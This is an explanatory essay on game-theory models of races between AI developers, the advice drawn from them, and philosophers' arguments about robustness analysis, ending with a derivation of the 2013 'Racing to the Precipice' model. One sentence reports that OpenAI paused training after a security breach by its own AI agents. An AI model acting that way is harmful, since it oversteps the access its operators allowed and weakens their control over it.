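# Testing the Robustness of Economic Models of AI Development Races Used in Policy Advice

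## Models of AI development races and the advice drawn from them

An economic model of an AI development race is a small mathematical description of competing developers, which may be research teams, companies or states. Each developer tries to build a powerful AI system before the others and decides how much care to take. Economists and governance researchers use such models to study when competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety, and what governments or developers could do about it. Much of the resulting advice rests on mathematical proofs. A proof shows what follows from a set of assumptions, so anyone acting on the advice needs to know how much the conclusion depends on those assumptions. Testing a model's robustness means dropping or changing the assumptions and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

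Nearly all of these models are stylised, meaning that they leave out most of what goes on in a real company or ministry in order to isolate a few causes. The economists Levin and Reiss called many early models of competition in research "stark and highly stylized" and complained that each left out important aspects of technology and competition. They also saw that economists accepted this because the most comprehensive models of the time were too complicated to solve on paper and could only be simulated. An economist can solve a model with four or five quantities, and a reader can see why it gives the answer it does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents the first of the AI race models discussed here, lists several refinements it leaves out and calls the simple version "enough to gain useful insights".

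### A race between two developers

Take two developers, A and B. In game theory, the branch of mathematics to which these models belong, they are the players. Each makes one choice, to be careful or to be fast, without seeing what the other chooses. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 and losing it 0. A fast developer always beats a careful one, and two developers that make the same choice have even chances. A careful winner never causes a disaster. A fast winner causes one with a probability of 20 percent, and the disaster leaves both developers with 0. On average, A then gets:

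| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50 | 0 |
| A is fast | 80 | 40 |

When both are fast, for example, A wins half the time and escapes disaster in 80 percent of those wins, which gives 40.

A does better by being fast whatever B does, because it gets 80 rather than 50 if B is careful and 40 rather than 0 if B is fast. B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast. This pair of choices is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Each gets 40 instead of the 50 it would have got if both had been careful, and the disaster risk (the probability that the race ends in catastrophe) is 20 percent instead of zero. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The news site Axios applied the term to the real industry in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

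Comparative statics examines how an equilibrium changes when one quantity changes. If a fast winner causes a disaster with probability *d*, then against a careful rival, speed yields 100(1 − *d*) on average and care yields 50, so speed is better as long as *d* is below one half. Against a fast rival, speed yields 50(1 − *d*) and care yields nothing, so speed is better whenever *d* is below 1. Once *d* passes one half, mutual care becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual speed, because neither developer gains by switching to speed alone. If the loser still gets 60 when its rival wins safely, perhaps because the technology benefits everyone, the threshold for mutual care falls to 20 percent.

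The same divide appears in a much richer model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026). When the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, firms continue regardless of what their rival does. When it is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops, so they face a coordination problem. The paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers seem to fit the high-risk case, but a public answer to a hypothetical question doesn't commit the speaker to anything and is weak evidence about anyone's payoffs.

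### Safety against speed, and who suffers the disaster

Nearly every race model makes some version of the example's assumption that safety slows a developer down. In the 2013 model, each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a developer divides its chips between serving customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer, so chips used for safety are unavailable for the other two. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), safety knowledge advances at its own fixed rate, and a developer that doesn't want to get ahead of it has to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the phrase "alignment tax" for the progress a developer gives up by testing whether its system behaves as people intend.

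The size of this tax matters a great deal. Gan's scenario covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that halves its research share, from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power, finishes the period in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is that small because computing power keeps growing, so the slower developer has more of it for its later work. Responsible practices may also offset some of the disadvantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that they help a company recruit and that competitors then copy them, although he grants that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real". In the two-developer example, a small enough tax removes the dilemma. If *d* stays at 20 percent but a careful developer has slightly more than a 40 percent chance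 of beating a fast one, instead of no chance, care is the better choice whatever the rival does.

The example also assumes a shared disaster, which takes everything from both developers, whichever of them caused it. Gan makes the same assumption, as do Fudenberg and Koh. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one developer destroys every developer's stake. This creates what he calls a hazard externality, in which a developer keeps the advantage of its own speed but counts only part of the danger that its speed adds. Other models make the disaster private, so that it harms only the careless developer. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a repeated race of this type between two companies. In each round, an unsafe company earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while a safe company earns 1.0 and 0.6 respectively. The only drawback of unsafe work is the risk of a setback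 at the end. This risk grows with the number of unsafe choices, and the setback harms only the winner, or both companies if they tie.

The outcome of a race model can depend on whom a disaster harms. In the two-developer example with *d* at 60 percent, if a disaster ruins both developers and B is fast, A gets 0 from care and 20 from speed, so mutual speed remains an equilibrium. Now suppose a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it, and the other can still finish the race and take the prize if it avoids a disaster of its own. Against a fast B, a careful A collects the prize whenever B ruins itself, which is worth 60. A fast A gets only 32: 20 from finishing first and surviving, and 12 from surviving after B has finished first and failed. Against a careful B, A gets 50 from care and 40 from speed. Mutual care is therefore the only equilibrium. When *d* is 20 percent, both developers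 still race even if a disaster ruins only the one that caused it. Still, a reader who pictures AI accidents as product failures and one who pictures a worldwide loss of control can draw opposite conclusions from otherwise identical models.

### From patent races to AI races

The basic design of these models comes from the economics of patents. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled *n* identical firms competing to make the same invention. Each firm invests a lump sum *x* at the start, which gives it a random completion date, and the first to finish wins the whole prize. If *h*(*x*) is the rate at which a firm's investment produces the invention, the expected wait is 1/(*n* × *h*(*x*)). Loury found that with more rivals each firm invests less, yet the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also titled *Market Structure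 and Innovation*, replaced the lump sum with a running cost that each firm pays until one of them wins, and found that more rivals then lead each firm to invest more.

Such reversals soon became familiar in the field. Reinganum pointed out that in the first patent-race games each firm chose its investment once, and she built a model in which firms choose a path of spending over time. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) reviews a dispute over whether an established monopolist will always outbid a newcomer for a patent. Reinganum had argued that adding uncertainty to the model may reverse the answer, and the original modellers replied that the reversal came from the order in which the firms move. Vickers saw the model's stark simplicity as both its strength and its weakness, and he thought no assumption about the order of moves was entirely satisfactory in models where firms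 commit once and for all.

A firm that loses a patent race loses its investment and a market. Armstrong and colleagues applied the patent-race model to AI in 2013 and added the possibility that the winner's product is a disaster for everybody. Most later models keep that possibility, but they differ in when each developer moves, what developers can see and how the danger builds up.

### Three pieces of advice

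The models give conflicting advice on whether developers should hide or reveal their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own, and they suggested that teams might in some situations "lock up their private knowledge". Thirteen years later, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* showed that if new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a developer can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain. According to Gan, if every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. He adds that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it also reaches foreign rivals.

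A second proposal is to have fewer developers. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging groups to merge, except in some situations where teams know only their own capability. In Gan's model, too, each developer races harder as the number of developers grows, provided that the danger from the whole industry at a given research effort does not depend on that number. Having fewer developers would also increase the profits of those that remain, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

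The third piece of advice is to slow down or pause. Researchers contrast racing, which is development at full speed, with pacing, which is development no faster than safety work can match. In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power goes into research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 4.1 percent. If only one developer adopts the same restraint, it achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

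By late 2026 these had become practical questions. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework capable of slowing AI development. The signatories said no company was in a position to slow down alone, Axios reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said his company had helped shape the wording and that a security breach by its own AI agents had forced it to pause model training. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk immediately backed the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*),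 as did Hassabis, who noted that the details still needed work (Yeni Şafak, *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*).

These executives endorsed only slowing AI development. In his November essay, Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". On 29 September, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan applied his model to the accord within weeks and concluded that it would not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speeding up as before.

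### Why the models carry so much weight

Economists can test their theories of patent races against records of what firms did. No race to transformative AI, meaning AI that would remake the economy and society, has finished yet, so nobody can count how many ended in disaster or check whether those with fewer developers went better. A government that wants to know how a merger or a speed limit on development would affect the risk of disaster has to reason from assumptions, and a model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

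Gan writes that the numbers in his model "describe a scenario" and are not estimates. His starting values, a takeoff period of 18 months and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He chose the strength of competition so that racing developers would put half their computing power into research. Some of the results shift considerably with these numbers. Averaged over the two orders in which he removes the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing when the assumed probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, and 44 percent when it is 25 percent. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition reproduces the racing speed he assumed, and no race has yet finished that could show how long the period will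 last.

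## Deductive validity and inductive robustness

In the two-developer race with a 20 percent chance of disaster, both developers choose speed. This follows from the payoffs, and would follow even if no company had ever faced payoffs like these. The conclusion has deductive validity, meaning that it must be true if the assumptions are true. More arithmetic on the same payoffs can't establish whether real AI companies will cut corners on safety. That takes inductive reasoning, which goes from examined cases to unexamined ones. A model's conclusion has inductive robustness when it holds across enough different and credible assumptions to support an inference about the world.

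### From a theorem to a claim about the world

Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, asked how two famous and very unrealistic economic models could explain anything about real markets and cities. In George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, each seller knows how good their own car is, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Quality, measured by what a car is worth to its owner, is spread evenly from zero upwards, and every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, so nobody will pay *p*, and no trade happens at any price. If sellers also know only the average quality, trade goes ahead.

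The other model is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard city, in which two kinds of coin stand for two groups of people. Anyone with too few neighbours of their own kind, say fewer than a third, moves to the nearest empty square that suits them. The city becomes sharply segregated, even though everyone would have been content to live where most of their neighbours belonged to the other group.

Akerlof and Schelling each proved or demonstrated something about an imaginary place, but both plainly wanted to say something about real ones. In Sugden's description of this gap, *x* is the thing to explain, *v*₁ is the cause of interest, and *v*₂ to *v*ₙ are everything else that might matter. The model shows how *v*₁ affects *x* when everything else has the particular values the modeller chose. The more interesting claim is that *v*₁ has this effect at other values too, including the actual ones. That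 claim can't be deduced from the model, because a deductive conclusion is never stronger than its premises. Sugden points out that if the modeller writes all the premises into the conclusion, so that it says cities would be segregated if people lived on a checkerboard, came in exactly two kinds, and so on, the result is a theorem with no empirical content.

He distinguishes three ways of inferring from a model to the world. Suppose that a cause F produces an outcome R in the model. If both occur in the world, a reader may explain R by inferring that F produces it there too. If only F has been observed, the reader may predict R. If only R has been observed, the reader may infer that F caused it, which philosophers call abduction. Only prediction is available for a catastrophe at the end of an AI race, since nobody has observed one. Lesser outcomes, such as shorter safety tests, allow explanation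 and abduction.

Hoyningen-Huene (2018), in *Sugden on Economic Models*, objects that the step from model to world is always abductive and that Sugden wrongly treats abduction as a kind of induction. Situations of type A or type B may lead to the same outcome, and a model of type A gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. For example, a company may shorten its safety tests because of rivalry, a shortage of staff or a sincere belief that the tests were useless. On this view, a model supplies one possible explanation, and someone still has to rule out the others.

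### What makes the leap reasonable

Sugden considers three possible grounds for drawing conclusions about the world from a model. One is John Stuart Mill's view that social causes add up as forces do in mechanics. If they did, an effect found in one set of circumstances would carry over to any other. Sugden sees no good argument that social causes generally behave this way, and in the two-developer race they don't. Against a careful rival, a developer that switches from care to speed gains 30 when the chance of disaster is 20 percent but loses 10 when it is 60 percent.

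Another possible ground is robustness. In Sugden's account, a robustness argument gives reasons to believe that a result from one model would also appear in a wide class of models, or in a general model that contains the first as a special case. He thinks theorists learn a good deal this way, above all about which assumptions a result depends on. He ran Schelling's model on a computer and kept finding segregation at various settings. He is confident that other settings would give the same result, and nearly as confident about cities laid out in triangles or hexagons. But these are inferences from some models to others, so the reasoning "remains in the world of models". He does allow that the real world resembles an immensely complicated model, which gives some reason to expect that a result that survives small complications will survive large ones. Given the difference in complexity, he advises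 great caution. He claims only that robustness can't be enough, though later writers cite him among those who deny that it has any value as evidence.

Sugden relies on credibility. Someone who knows that Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit are segregated will expect the same of Cleveland, because similar forces probably operate there. A model city can be added to that list if it could exist. He compares such models to realistic novels, whose characters are invented but behave as real people would. The assumptions should fit together and fit what is known about causes in the real world. The assumptions of a race model would fit together badly if developers calculated the odds of catastrophe exactly but failed to notice a rival's product launch. Sugden admits that he can't give anything like a complete account of credibility.

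His argument is harder to apply to AI races than to cities. Readers can place the checkerboard among cities they know, but they could group a race to transformative AI with patent races, arms races or ordinary competition between software companies. Their choice will affect which race models seem credible.

### Independent routes to one result

The modern case for robustness analysis began in biology. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He was proposing that theorists who can't build one realistic model should build several unrealistic ones, each with different simplifications, and look for results they have in common.

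The philosopher William Wimsatt later made this idea part of a general account of how fallible people can reach reliable conclusions. A long argument is less reliable than its weakest step. If an argument has five steps, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59 percent. But if five independent one-step arguments support the same conclusion, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is 1 in 100,000. This is why measurements of Avogadro's constant, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, were such strong evidence that molecules exist. Scientists used many unrelated methods to measure it, and their results would have been very unlikely to agree if there were no molecules.

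Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned Levins's slogan into a four-step procedure, using predator-prey models. Let *V* be the number of prey and *P* the number of predators. In the simplest model, the prey population grows at the rate *rV* − *aVP* and the predator population at the rate *baVP* − *mP*, where *r* is the growth rate of prey without predators, *m* the death rate of predators, *a* the rate of capture and *b* the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. Setting both expressions to zero gives the average populations, *P* = *r*/*a* and *V* = *m*/(*ab*), so there are *rb*/*m* predators for each prey animal. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so the ratio shifts in favour of the prey. For example, with *b* at 0.2, if the pesticide lowers *r* from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises *m* from 0.3 to 0.4, the number of predators per prey animal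 falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

Weisberg first checks whether other models give the same result. If the habitat can support only *K* prey, the ratio becomes *r*(*abK* − *m*)/(*aKm*), which also falls when *r* falls and *m* rises. The result still holds if each predator can eat only a limited amount. In the simplest model, both populations rise and fall in regular cycles forever, but even a slight limit on the number of prey removes those cycles. Since one model can yield both a robust result and a fragile one, it makes little sense to call a whole model robust.

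The second step is to find the structure that the models share and that generates the result. In these models, the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. Joining this structure to the result gives what Weisberg, following Levins, calls a robust theorem: other things being equal, where this structure exists, a general pesticide will favour the prey. Third, the theorist interprets the mathematics as a statement about real animals. The last step is to look for disturbances that would break the link between structure and result.

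Even then the theorem is only conditional. To apply it, a theorist needs reason to think that the structure exists in the case at hand and that nothing else interferes. Weisberg says direct investigation is the most reliable way to find out. As a substitute, he suggests that if a sufficiently varied set of models of a phenomenon all contain the structure, the real phenomenon very likely has it too. That inference seems too strong for AI races, since most of the models descend from the same patent-race design and may share a structure only because one modeller took it from another.

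### Three kinds of assumption

In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) extended Weisberg's argument from biology to economics, where researchers spend much of their time deriving known results from slightly different assumptions. They defend this practice by sorting assumptions according to their role in the model.

A substantial assumption describes the model's central causal mechanism and is meant to be true. In a race model, for example, skimping on safety helps a developer to win and also makes disaster more likely. A Galilean assumption leaves out a real influence to isolate the mechanism, as Galileo used a smooth plane to reduce friction. Many race models leave out governments that might intervene and customers who might abandon an unsafe company. A tractability assumption serves only to keep the mathematics manageable. A single line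 of a model can contain two kinds of assumption. The 2013 model subtracts safety from capability, which combines the substantial assumption that safety slows a team down with the tractability assumption that the effect is exact subtraction.

Suppose a modeller changes an assumption and the result disappears. If the assumption was substantial, this is not a problem, because the model was meant to show that the result depends on that mechanism. If it was Galilean, the modeller has found another cause that matters, and the original claim still holds wherever that cause is absent. If it was a tractability assumption, the result probably came from a mathematical convenience that corresponds to nothing in the world. Kuorikoski and colleagues therefore regard only the last kind of failure as a real problem for learning from a model. Tractability assumptions are also hard to test, because often no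 realistic version exists and the modeller can only replace one falsehood with another and see whether the result still holds.

Kuorikoski and colleagues' main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one region. Krugman assumed that a fixed fraction of any goods "melts" on the way to market, like an iceberg, which saved him from modelling a transport industry. He also gave consumers preferences of a mathematically convenient form. Other economists replaced both assumptions with different convenient ones, and industry still clustered when transport was cheap, firms had strong market power and large-scale production cut costs. Later, two economists added a cost of shipping farm goods, which Krugman had left out, and cheap transport of manufactured goods no longer guaranteed clustering. Kuorikoski and colleagues count this as the discovery of a further cause rather than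 a refutation.

That verdict suits a theorist who wants to know whether a mechanism can produce a result, but an adviser has to be stricter. Governments act in a world where farm goods cost money to ship and customers desert unsafe companies. A recommendation that fails once the model includes such influences is a bad one, even if the theorem still holds.

Modellers can also disagree about how to classify an assumption. Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that modellers often can't tell in advance which kind an assumption is, and that they may reclassify it after a test fails. In race models, the order of moves is likely to cause such disagreements. One modeller may have developers choose simultaneously because this is easier to solve, and another because real companies keep their plans secret. If the result changes when developers take turns, the first would conclude that the original result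 was an artefact of the simplification, while the second would conclude that secrecy affects the race.

### Can derivations count as evidence?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long defended economists against the complaint that their assumptions are unrealistic. In *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2007), she sees nothing wrong with assumptions that work like Galileo's polished plane. But she argues that other unrealistic assumptions can be totally misleading, and that they may be hard to avoid given the nature of current economic theory. A rigorous proof can still owe its result to the extra assumptions that made it possible. She has also complained that economists rarely test these assumptions, although these are the ones that most need testing. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that economists did test them in the work on Krugman's model, but leave open how common such tests are.

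A dispute over Schelling's city shows how hard it can be to say which claim has passed such a test. Later work found that if people always want more integration, and don't care whether they are in the majority or the minority, the pattern depends on how the city is laid out. Cartwright took this as evidence against the robustness of Schelling's result. Sugden replied in 2009 that these people have wholly different preferences from those in Schelling's model, so the finding does not bear on Schelling's result. Sugden seems right about the theorem, but the finding still matters to anyone who doesn't know what real residents want.

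James Woodward, another philosopher, warned in 2006 against treating all robustness as one thing. He distinguished four types, which Thoma (2012) builds on in *On the Robustness of Economic Models*. Measurement robustness means that different instruments give the same value. Inferential robustness means that the same data support the same conclusion under different background assumptions. Derivational robustness means that different modelling assumptions imply the same result. The fourth type is the stability of a causal relationship when circumstances change. Woodward denied that derivational robustness makes a conclusion more credible, and he argued that a case for one type doesn't automatically carry over to another. Two derivations depend only on their premises, unlike two thermometers, which both respond to the temperature of the room. A race modeller who calls a result robust may mean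 only that several sets of equations imply it, while an official may take this to mean that it will hold in practice.

Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that the types differ. They reply that modelling is also a fallible way of getting from causal beliefs to new conclusions, and that its most obvious source of error is the false assumptions added for convenience. Showing that a conclusion doesn't need them removes one reason for doubt. This works only if there was already some reason to believe the substantial assumptions.

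Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised a more basic objection in 1993, which Weisberg and Kuorikoski and colleagues both discuss at length. If several models imply the same result and at least one of them is true, the result is true. If all of them are false, or if nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence for the result, because it may reflect only something the models share. For example, every model in which natural selection is the only force acting on a population implies that the population is infinite. That result is perfectly robust but false, because no population is infinite. Orzack and Sober concluded that Levins was offering confirmation without observation.

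Levins denied that robustness analysis does without observation, which he said enters when the theorist chooses the core of the model and again when somebody tests its predictions. Weisberg adds that robustness analysis only identifies the theorem, and that confidence in the theorem comes from past success in describing similar things with the same mathematics. Kuorikoski and colleagues point out that a model that is false as a whole can contain true parts. If a theorist trusts a model's mechanism more than its mathematical conveniences, learning that a result needs only the mechanism is a good reason to trust the result more. The infinite population in models of natural selection, for example, is a mathematical convenience and not something that natural selection could bring about.

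In 2025 Orzack and Sober, now writing with McLoone, objected that a derivation is a logical truth, so learning of it should not change any probability. Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, replies that this holds only for someone who already knows every consequence of their own beliefs, which no modeller does. On his account, robustness strengthens the link between a model's core and its result. It supports a claim about the world only indirectly, where observations already support the core.

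Lehtinen also explains that the gain is largest when modellers seriously suspected that an assumption was producing the result and then derived the result without it. Dropping an assumption that everybody thought harmless adds almost nothing. Each further success adds less than the one before, and repeating a derivation from the same assumptions adds nothing, although repeating an experiment can be worthwhile.

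### Models that share an assumption

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) argue in *Buyer beware* that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis, and that it is a method of discovery, not of confirmation. They give two reasons. The first is that modellers never manage to test all the false assumptions in a family of models. The second, which is the most important objection for AI races, is that the models are rarely independent, since modellers in the same field use the same framework and pick assumptions that will deliver the result.

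A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that ten race models all imply that more developers mean a higher disaster risk, and that all ten falsely assume that each developer chooses its level of safety once and never revises it. Before seeing any of the models, a reader gives the conclusion a 50 percent chance of being true of the world. Suppose also that if the conclusion is true, every model will imply it. If it is false, the reader sees a 40 percent chance that the shared assumption alone will make all ten models imply it anyway. If the shared assumption does not do this, each model still has an independent 20 percent chance of implying the conclusion because of a simplification specific to that model.

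A single model then has a 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 chance of yielding the conclusion if the conclusion is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, the reader should give the conclusion a probability of 1/(1 + 0.52), or 66 percent. If *n* models all yield it, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2ⁿ). The last column of the table gives the result for models that share nothing, each with an independent 52 percent chance of yielding the conclusion if it is false.

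| Number of models that give the result | Probability if all share the assumption | Probability if they share nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 70% | 79% |
| 5 | 71% | 96% |
| 10 | 71% | 99.9% |

Nine extra models raise the probability by about 6 percentage points, and adding more that share the assumption could never raise it above 1/1.4, or 71 percent. The percentages are invented, but there is always a ceiling, which depends only on the reader's initial probability and the chance that the shared assumption produces the result on its own. Suppose an eleventh modeller lets developers revise their choices. The new model is just as unrealistic in other ways and has the same 52 percent chance of misleading, but for unrelated reasons. If it gives the same result, it and any one of the original ten together raise the probability to 79 percent, more than all ten originals could.

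Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, describes two rooms of possible witnesses to a murder. In Room A at most one person saw the murder, and the others can only guess or lie. If they all name the same suspect without having colluded, a detective learns something from their agreement, because the real witness, if there is one, has probably named that suspect too. In Room B either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and all of them are committed to giving the same answer, so after hearing one the detective learns nothing from the rest. Similarly, if models share an assumption that determines their result, agreement among them adds no evidence beyond the first model's result.

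Some race models contradict each other. One might assume that a disaster would harm everyone, and another that it would harm only the developer that caused it. They can't both be right about the same disaster. If a piece of advice holds in both models, a government may not need to know which is right, but only if the models together cover the serious possibilities.

Harris uses the two rooms to argue against a theory that Jonah Schupbach published in 2018. For Schupbach, a new way of getting the same result counts as evidence when it eliminates a rival explanation. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, and one explanation was a sexual drive in the pollen. Particles of inorganic matter moved in the same way, which ruled out that explanation and strengthened Einstein's later one, that molecules were colliding with the grains. Harris accepts the theory for experiments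 like these but not for most sets of models. A fact about the world can explain a model's result only if we also suppose that the model is a good guide to the world. When two models' assumptions conflict, a modeller may think that at most one of them can be a good guide, as in Room A. A modeller who thinks the conflict irrelevant will expect the same result from both, as in Room B, which leaves no rival explanation to eliminate. Lehtinen rejects Schupbach's formal proof on other grounds but keeps the idea that a useful test targets an assumption that might be responsible for the result.

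Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, in *Robustness Analysis Disclaimer*, answered both of Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's arguments. If a single untested falsehood disqualified a model, they say, nobody could learn anything about gravity from a model with a slightly inaccurate gravitational constant. They hold that confidence comes in degrees and grows as more assumptions pass the test. They also argue that whole models don't need to be independent of one another, as long as modellers have no reason to think that if one convenient assumption misleads them, its replacement will mislead them in the same way. They expect competition among researchers to help, since an economist can build a reputation by showing that a rival's result is fragile. But Thoma, after examining economists' models of herd behaviour, concluded that shared biases, and the habit of choosing models because they yield the result,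 rule out this sort of confirmation.

The two sides are closer on the central point than their papers' titles suggest. Kuorikoski and colleagues grant that if a whole field rests on assumptions that nobody questions, no amount of robustness analysis will bring it closer to the real causes, but they doubt that this describes economics or biology. The study of AI races is much younger and smaller than either field, so listing the assumptions that somebody has dropped is more useful than counting the papers that agree.

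### Five checks for a race model

Researchers can check a race model in five ways. Proof checking, parameter sweeps and structural changes stay within what Sugden calls the world of models, while behavioural tests and comparisons with cases use observations.

- In proof checking, someone derives the result again, on paper or with software. This can expose a mistake, or an assumption that the modeller used without stating it. It can't show that any assumption is true.
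- A parameter sweep recomputes the result over many numerical settings while the structure of the model stays fixed. Trying the two-developer race at different chances of disaster is a sweep on a small scale. Every run shares the model's structure, so even ten thousand runs can't show whether that structure is producing the result.
- A structural change replaces part of the model's form. Take the two-developer race with a 60 percent chance of disaster for everyone, where mutual speed is still an equilibrium if both choose at the same moment. If A chooses first and B sees the choice, B will answer care with care, for a payoff of 50 instead of 40, and speed with speed, for 20 instead of 0. A therefore chooses care, and the race to disaster disappears.
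- In a behavioural test, people or language models play the game, and the researcher compares their choices with the predicted ones. This tests the assumption that players find the equilibrium and stick to it. Whether the heads of companies and governments would choose as the players do is a further inductive step.
- A comparison with cases sets the model beside the record of what developers and states have done, for example whether companies tested less when a rival was close behind. This is the only one of the five that observes the actors whom the advice concerns. But the cases are few, and the same behaviour may have several explanations.

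## The 2013 race model and what its proofs establish

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues derive all their results in about three pages of algebra, which can be checked by hand. The formulas are correct, but the abstract makes a stronger claim about knowledge and danger than the formulas support, and other researchers have repeated that claim.

### The set-up

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, which sums up its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities are independent random numbers between 0 and *μ*, with all values equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

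The ceiling *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If *μ* is 0.5, that point is twice the largest possible difference in capability, so the most reckless team could beat the most able one. If *μ* is 4, the point makes up for only a quarter of the largest possible difference.

A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at an enmity of 0.4, a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. So enmity depends partly on hostility, but it also falls when the disaster gets worse.

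Enmity in the 2013 model also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, so the model already covers disasters far worse than defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states in which a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*. It allows *C* to be larger than 1, so that the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the gain from winning, and presents this as a departure from the 2013 model. But adding the same number to every payoff, or dividing them all by the same positive number, doesn't change anyone's choices. Adding *C* and dividing by 1 + *C* gives payoffs of 1, 1 − *W*/(1 + *C*) and 0, which are the 2013 payoffs with *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*). For example, if *W* is 1 and *C* is 4, enmity is 0.2. The new outcomes that Roussel and colleagues find must therefore come from their other changes, such as letting each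 state choose only between racing and pausing.

### Deriving the equilibrium

In the scenario with no information, teams don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research at the time, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams are in the same position, so in the equilibrium they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

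Suppose one team now cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. This changes who wins only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε, which happens with probability ε/*μ*. In that case its expected payoff rises from (1 − *e*)*s* to *s*, a gain of *es*. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its victory is now less safe by ε. The expected gain, ε*es*/*μ*, equals the expected loss, ε/*n*, when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

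With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. If more capable teams always end up with higher scores, a team with capability *x* wins when all *n* − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (*x*/*μ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighing gain against loss as before, but separately for each *x*, gives *e*(*n* − 1)*s* = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is *s* = *x*/*k*, where *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, so less capable teams take more risk.

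Armstrong and colleagues assume without proof that scores rise with capability. They argue that a team whose extra capability made it less likely to win would discard some of it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later proved the point in a more general model of two competing states, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

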